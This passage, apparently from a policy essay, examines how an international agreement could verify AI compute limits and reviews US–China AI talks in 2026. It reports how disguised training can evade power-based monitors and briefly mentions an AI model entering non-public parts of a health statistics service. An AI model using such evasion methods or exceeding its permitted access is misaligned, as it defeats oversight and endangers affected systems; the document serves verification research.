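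A joint baseline would estimate how many AI chips exist and where they are, how large a facility must be before outsiders can find it, and how reliably a monitor can distinguish training a model from serving users or doing unrelated computing. It would also estimate how long each monitoring method takes and how often it misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty faced a similar problem, because the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons with a detector. They argue that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Measuring what a chip is doing is a narrower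 problem, and researchers have made more progress on it.

### Finding the chips

So few companies can make AI chips that a worldwide inventory is plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total.

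Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, they could fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so governments could probably do better. But American negotiators would care most about chips in China, and the inventory gives no location more specific than the country for 1.12 million of those.

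Another approach is to look for data centres in satellite images. A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every such facility in its sample from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this one study. A government with better images might find smaller sites, while an operator who tried to conceal a facility might hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

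A visible building with a large, steady demand for electricity could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI facility. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

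Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit they have to police. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, this is how many chips a developer would need to reach various totals within 90 days:

| Total training compute (operations) | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 |
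| 10^27 | 320,000 |

Satellites would probably find a facility large enough for the two higher totals, but not one sized for the two lower totals. Treaty proposals set limits across this whole range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, so it has to rely on tracking chips. It would allow no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites, and 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

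### Telling what known chips are doing

When many chips train a model together, they compute for a fraction of a second, exchange results, and start again. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Power use is less regular when chips serve users, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the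 disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so a new disguise might lower the rate again.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor built only from recordings of permitted work on an H200 GPU. It treats anything unlike that work as suspicious, so building it required no examples of violations. In a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

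That result depended on a good reference recording. The software uses one part of the recording to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson left idle periods and one kind of permitted work out of the first part but kept idle periods in the second, idling scored as so unusual that the alarm threshold rose sharply. The software then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have thought it was working perfectly. Kimpson recommends a positive control, in which inspectors run training they know about and check whether the monitor detects it. This would have exposed the fault, although it does not expose every flaw in a reference recording.

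Both studies used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design. Like the early test explosions in Nevada, they provide good data about one setting but little about others.

A treaty would more likely put a power meter on a whole data centre than on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this disguise made training take about two to four times as much compute.

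At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute reading, each facility would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such readings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings into a day-long test, which reduces the rate to about 0.1 per cent per test. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If inspectors began a new test every day at 500 of them, they would still get about 180 false alarms a year. By comparison, in 1963 the American and Soviet governments could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

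The method also detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of computing can produce. All its results at this scale come from simulated data. The team plans to measure real training on many chips but does not yet have the equipment.

Power readings are a poor guide to how much computing a chip has done. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on its voltage, the number format and even the numbers it multiplies, much as an explosion's seismic signal depends on the surrounding rock. The same three researchers measured Nvidia A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They found that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.) Additional restrictions and checks, including re-running the declared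 work, reduced the figure to 0.059. If that figure held for a facility with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the output of 5,900 chips, enough to pass 10^25 operations in 90 days.

### Checking records and asking people

Inspectors could also check the operator's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute short codes, called hashes, from the data passing through. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash alone. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors would then choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

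If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. The device is still only a design, and it would not directly reveal undeclared work whose results stayed inside the building.

Inspectors would check a record by repeating the computation and comparing the results. But AI chips round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences are usually predictable when a model is serving users, provided the inspector knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya used ordinary processors to reproduce calculations from several types of Nvidia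 chip down to the last bit, including a complete pass through one small model. If inspectors cannot match every bit, they could use the statistical test in *DiFR* (2025) to check whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

Training is harder to repeat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding differences build up over longer stretches of recomputation, so inspectors would need to check short stretches and the operator would have to record its progress more often. Recomputation also cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine it with sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a facility did.

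Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Baker and colleagues also suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These sources need no new technology and could reveal hidden sites as well as undeclared work at known ones. But nobody knows how reliable these sources would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A joint baseline could hardly include an error rate for these sources, because neither government would tell the other what its intelligence agencies can see.

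### How soon the methods could be ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include building a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could run sensitive checks.

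| Method | Stage reached | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts, cameras | ready to use | immediate, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews | ready to use | little preparation |
| Network recording device | design | a few months for a demonstration |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | design | under two years to design and test |
| Metering inside new chips | no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |

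These estimates measure different things. A small team might build a demonstration device in months, but rival governments would want to test it for much longer before relying on it. Only the estimate for metering inside chips includes widespread use, and it totals five and a half to eight years. The shorter estimates may also be optimistic, because the researchers generally want governments to fund this work.

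How quickly monitoring detects a violation also matters. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in three days. A check of the records a month later might prove a violation, but the model would already exist. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that if available compute keeps growing during a pause in AI development, a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner. The other side then has less time to respond, so monitoring that was fast enough when the agreement began may later be too slow.

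### What a compute limit would limit

The faster training methods improve, the faster a compute limit would weaken. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, developers need only 1/g as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. After t years, a run at the fixed limit would match one that used g^t times as much compute when the limit was set.

One estimate, in the review *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central figure gives g = 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7. A fixed limit would therefore loosen as follows:

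| Halving time | g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8 | 1.8 times | 6 times | 18 times |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 | 2.7 times | 20 times | 140 times |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 | 6.3 times | 260 times | 10,000 times |

At the central rate, developers limited to 10^24 operations could, after three years, train models that would have needed 2 × 10^25 at the start. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times their limit. After about 17 months, developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding that limit.

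The range in the table is wide, and even the central figure may be too low. The study covers models only up to 2023, and the review notes that other measures show much faster progress. The gain also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but finds that the gain may have been only 20-fold for very small runs. These gains correspond to g values of 2.7 and 1.35.

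The proposed seismic threshold of magnitude 4.75 had a similar weakness because it would have allowed tests about four times as large in Nevada as at the main Soviet site. Suppose one country's developers improve their training efficiency by a factor of 2.7 a year and another's by 1.8. After three years, the first country would get 3.4 times as much from the same compute limit. This gap would be harder to correct than the seismic one because training efficiency keeps changing and companies often keep their best methods secret.

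The obvious remedy is to lower the limit by a factor of g every year. To do this, negotiators would need to know how fast the compute required for a given capability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes this measure from the rise in capability at a given level of compute. Negotiators could use the second measure to work out what an unchanged limit would allow.

A falling limit would also be harder to police. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. After three and a half years at the central rate, about 10,000 H100s would achieve the same result, and satellite detection becomes unreliable at roughly that number. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden facilities will fail before other parts of verification do.

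Developers can also improve results by using more compute after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). If this extra compute is worth as much as multiplying the training compute by h, a run at the limit achieves what once took h × g^t times as much training compute. For illustration, if h were 10, three years of progress would loosen the limit about 200-fold instead of 20-fold. The value of h depends on the task and on how much the user spends.

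This makes it less useful to tell training from serving users, because a model may gain capability from the extra compute while serving users. The distinction is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so much of the work is generating text, as it is when serving users. Neither of the H200 studies tested reinforcement learning.

### Trials that could supply the missing data

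Rival governments could measure many of the missing numbers together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits and inspections of data centres as steps towards an international agency. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* recommends learning from the American Vela programme and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. There is also support in China, where Tsinghua University published Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which urges Chinese, American and other scientists to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific task.

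In a trial like the one in 1988, each country could provide a data centre and let the other install sensors. The two teams would first record known work, including training, and fix their alarm thresholds. The host would then run training, serving and unrelated computing on a secret schedule, which it would reveal only after the visitors had written down what they thought was happening. Each team could also install its own meter beside the other's to find any differences between the instruments before a dispute arose. They could use openly available models to avoid exposing trade secrets. The trial should include Chinese chips as well as American ones, since the hardware experiments described here all used Nvidia's.

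Establishing error rates would take many trials, not one successful demonstration. If the monitors recognised all of 300 independent training runs, the teams could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than about 1 per cent of similar runs. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent a day with the same confidence would take about 3,000 days of monitoring without a false alarm, which ten facilities could complete in ten months. The two countries would therefore need a programme closer to the work of the Group of Scientific Experts than to a single exchange of visits.

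Other trials could test the search for hidden chips. Each government could give the other satellite images of buildings whose use and size it knew, including small data centres, and count how many of the data centres the other side's analysts found. Inspectors could count the chips at a site where the host had deliberately put a few errors in the inventory. The two countries could also train models with the same amount of compute every year and publish the results. The results would give them a shared minimum estimate of g, though companies with secret methods might be improving faster.

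The effectiveness of monitoring is hardest to measure against a disguise that nobody has tried before. To test this, each host could ask its own specialists to try to mislead the visitors during part of the trial. The two governments could then report how often the specialists succeeded, without revealing their methods.

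## Who is establishing shared facts about AI in 2026

Nobody is yet running trials like these. Two large scientific panels review the evidence on AI, and American and Chinese experts meet unofficially, but these scientists have no authority to speak for their governments. The American and Chinese governments began a new series of talks on AI risks in 2026 but have not announced any joint technical work.

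### The scientific panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report during a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members to its advisory panel.

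The writers summarise existing research and do not recommend policies. The advisory panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include, so no government can block a finding. The report describes disagreements among experts. This is an improvement on the 1958 report, which hid a disagreement about earthquakes inside a single range. But the 2026 report does not show which findings the American or Chinese government accepts. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States had declined to back this edition, although it had backed the previous one.

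The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same country. They write a yearly summary of existing research for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, the Associated Press reported.

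Both panels resemble the UN's 1950s committee on fallout more than the Conference of Experts. They can give governments a common introduction to the subject, but they cover topics as different as jobs and biological weapons. They also cannot require anyone to hand over data, so they would not see, for example, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out two months before Claude Mythos Preview's hacking result and ten months before GPT-6 Astra's. The short updates help, but someone has to decide which new results justify one.

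### Unofficial meetings

Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called for international research on verification.

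The participants publish statements that they all support, so readers learn little about where they disagree. They also do not test models together, which matters for their red line on cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a well-protected simulated network, but nobody was defending it. The scientists would need to agree on what counts as serious damage and which tests are realistic enough before they could say whether the model had crossed their line.

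In 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a smaller exchange on AI in national security. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Such work can matter, since mismatched Russian and English texts prolonged the seismograph dispute of 1959.

Unofficial meetings can produce ideas that governments later use, such as the sealed seismic stations scientists proposed at Pugwash in 1962. But officials can mistake an informal remark for a government's position, as Khrushchev may have done over inspections. When unofficial experts suggest a test or a definition, only governments can commit to accepting the result.

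### The official talks of 2026

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not announce a second. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support in the United States, but it could make Chinese officials less willing to share anything. In 1958 the Soviet delegate to the conference on surprise attack accused the West of using technical talks to gather military information.

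The talks resumed in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI held under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" but gives little detail about their content.

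On 20 September Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that China had not yet said whether it would accept. The US had kept its chip export controls out of the proposal.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on the last day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the next day. The governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had not accepted any limit on AI.

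The U.S. and Chinese announcements differed slightly. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but elsewhere the term usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities. The two governments should agree on a meaning before either has to decide whether the arrangement covers an accident with an ordinary model.

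### The November round

By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate November round of the dialogue, named any participants, or announced a technical working group.

On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet the following week. He said the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel, the most concrete technical agenda either government had described. But as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

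Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese state account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue.

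The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. As reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he named this as one of the trip's main achievements and did not mention testing methods or the alert channel. The Chinese account in Xiong includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military decisions. The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither of the other two accounts supports this. It adds that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

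On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since their September announcements did not specify who would take part. Officials may also have met privately or postponed the round. The governments have published nothing to suggest that technical experts compared evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

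The AI talks are also vulnerable to the dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the summit did not resolve the dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that the new restrictions would test the détente. Having the same two officials lead the talks on trade and AI gives the AI talks senior attention, but it also makes it easier for either government to use them as leverage.

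### What counts as an incident

The alert channel is the narrowest task the two governments have taken on, but even it requires some shared technical findings. EconoTimes reports that the governments have not publicly specified who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

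OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Bessent's September proposal covered threats to national security, so American officials could reasonably have decided not to report this incident under it.

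*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the Chinese and US governments report cases in which a model escapes or gets out of control. The Australian incident would probably qualify under that rule, even though the known harm was small. The post also proposed that the two sides first define a "major risk" and serious loss of control, then agree on reporting deadlines and the consequences of failing to report. This was not an official agenda, but the account said someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told it that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

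Experts could make progress on this without exchanging secrets. Each side could decide separately which of twenty published incidents it would report, and then they could compare lists. The differences would show where the definition needed work.

Even with a good definition, the channel would still depend on a government choosing to report its own accident. The government would also have to know about the accident, so it would need companies to report promptly.

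### What governments say they want

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, could give the American government more evidence about its own industry. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

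All six companies are American, so the accord cannot establish facts jointly with China, but it may be useful preparation for doing so. The American government owned its nuclear test data in 1958, whereas its AI negotiators can only offer what companies let them see and share. Whether the accord changes this depends on what the auditors examine and who receives their results.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for it on 30 November. His office said that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency, and that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

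The G20 is a sensible place to try this because the United States and China are both members. But in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), and the United States has voted against the UN panel. Burnham may get further with a statement of principle, since Xi and Bessent have both used similar language about human control. Such a principle is easy to accept as long as nobody has to say how an inspector would check it. The proposals on disclosure and independent checks would be harder to agree on, but they are the ones that could produce evidence.

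Chinese official publications have become more explicit about the dangers of AI. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

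These statements make it more plausible that Chinese officials would take joint technical work seriously, but they do not show what data China would share or which institute would represent it. The two governments may also want different forums. The American government has preferred to deal with China directly, while Yuyuan Tantian argued that more countries should have a voice.

### How the efforts compare

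The test-ban talks suggest checking whether both rivals are present with authority, bring their own data, address a narrow question, and can revise their findings.

| Effort | Both governments present with authority? | Do they bring their own data? | Narrow question? | Can findings be revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | no; US did not back the 2026 edition | no; writers review existing research | no | yes; new editions and short updates |
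| UN scientific panel | no; members serve personally | no; members review existing research | no | yes; yearly report |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | no | no | sometimes, as with red lines | by a later statement |
| Brookings–Tsinghua exchange | no | no known exchange of test data | partly; AI in national security | informally |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | yes | no public sign of it | yes for incidents, no for the rest | no procedure announced |
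| White House Accord | US only | possibly, through company audits | fairly; companies' internal controls | first standards due January 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | both are in the G20, but neither has signed up | no plan announced | no | not settled |

The government AI institutes' joint testing exercises do better on data and narrowness of scope, but China does not take part. The US–China dialogue is the only effort in which both governments participate with authority, but it has no known technical group.

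The largest gap is therefore the lack of an official group in which American and Chinese experts examine measurements from both sides. The other shortcomings would be easier to fix. Bessent and He could use one page of instructions to give a group its authority, a narrow question and a date for reviewing its findings. Getting useful data would take longer, because companies would have to cooperate and each government would have to decide what it could safely reveal.

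Testing methods look like the most promising subject for such a group. Bessent planned to discuss them in Shenzhen, along with checks on advanced systems before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Official Chinese summaries have not listed this topic, so the Chinese government may not agree. But Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that revealed no sensitive details. Joint tests of open-weight models would fit that description.

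## Whether fact-finding should come before negotiation

The American and Chinese governments could set up an official technical group on AI now or wait until they know whether they want an agreement that limits AI. Eisenhower and Khrushchev argued over much the same choice in 1958.

The case for starting fact-finding now depends on three premises: rivals can agree on evidence, agreed evidence leaves negotiators less to argue about, and governments agree more easily before they have positions to protect. The test-ban talks partly support each premise.

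### Talks that serve other purposes

Rivals have agreed on evidence when the question was narrow and someone had good measurements, as they did on the sound of explosions in 1958 and the yields of Soviet tests in 1988. They failed to agree in 1959 because the answer would have affected how many inspectors entered the Soviet Union.

A government can join technical talks without caring much about what they find. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, identifies the three aims of arms control negotiations as disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have often pursued several at once. A government seeking advantage could use technical talks to delay limits while its own programme moved ahead. Khrushchev predicted in April 1958 that a study of controls would only cause delay. With AI, the leading country would have the most to gain from stalling.

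NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act when its opponents break an agreement, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. During technical fact-finding there would be no treaty to break yet, but members of the group might still hesitate to report that the other side had withheld data.

Technical talks delay a treaty only if governments would otherwise be negotiating one. The United States and China are not negotiating limits on AI, so a technical group would not delay a treaty unless the two governments agreed to wait for its results. They could also set a fixed end date for the group and require every report to list the data each side requested and did not receive. Stalling would then be visible within months, without anyone having to make an accusation.

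### What agreed facts can settle

The 1958 report gave diplomats a starting point, but shared findings can resolve only the disagreements that depend on facts. Experts could not tell Kennedy or Khrushchev whether three inspections a year were enough, because the answer depended on how much risk each was willing to take.

The two sides may also not be open to a deal, and measurements cannot change that. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it.

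Experts can still show governments what they would be choosing between. Suppose a monitoring method has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a hidden training run each time inspectors use it. If the checks are independent, four of them have an 87 per cent chance of detecting the run. Experts can test whether the 40 per cent figure is right and whether the checks are independent. Governments then have to decide whether to accept a 13 per cent chance of missing the run. This would make it harder to present a preference about risk as a technical objection, though it would not guarantee a deal.

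### Findings that go out of date

Neither government has yet accepted a compute limit or an inspection quota that it would have to defend, which is a good reason to start fact-finding early. But their positions are not completely open, because the dispute over American chip exports already makes any finding about the quality of Chinese chips sensitive.

An early finding can also give a government a position to defend. The Soviet government defended the 1958 report for years because the report supported a ban on terms that suited Moscow. If the experts had reported later, with data from more than one explosion, their report might have needed less revision.

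AI makes this problem worse. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete grows 2.4-fold every six months.

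A technical group should concentrate on methods and margins of error, because findings about these will probably last longer. A list of what the best model can do might be out of date within weeks, but an estimate of how much two competent teams' test results usually differ could remain useful for a year or more.

The group should also give each finding an expiry date, after which the finding lapses unless both sides renew it. Under an ordinary review, a finding stands until both sides agree to change it, so the side that benefits can refuse to discuss new data, as the Soviet delegation did for ten months in 1959. An expiry date gives some power to the side that dislikes the finding, but if the group has published its data, other scientists can still check whether the finding holds.

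Governments also cannot choose when an agreement becomes possible. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can open the way to arms control. The test-ban negotiators of 1994 could move quickly on seismology because the Group of Scientific Experts had started work long before them. If governments wait for a political opening before testing methods, the opening may close before they finish.

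### The disclosure problem

Any monitoring that proves compliance may also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections if they did not also reveal its secrets.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The attempt therefore comes to light, through success or detection, with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if

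[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is the most the cheater could lose if the agreement ended, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. For illustration, let S be 2, G be 10 and k be 0.2. If λ is 10 per cent, the monitor needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If λ rises to 15 per cent, it needs 59 per cent. The faster a state can gain an advantage by cheating, the closer the monitoring has to be, which is bad news for agreements on AI.

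Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that point came at a 50 per cent chance of detection, an agreement would be possible in the first example but not in the second. If monitoring revealed only whether the other state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and the model implies that some agreement would always be possible.

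Inspections often threaten to expose a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted them partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. A country behind in AI might similarly want to hide how few working chips it had. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. A refusal to share data is worth recording, but it does not prove cheating.

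The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Harack and colleagues cite this treaty as a case where new verification methods gave governments more political options.

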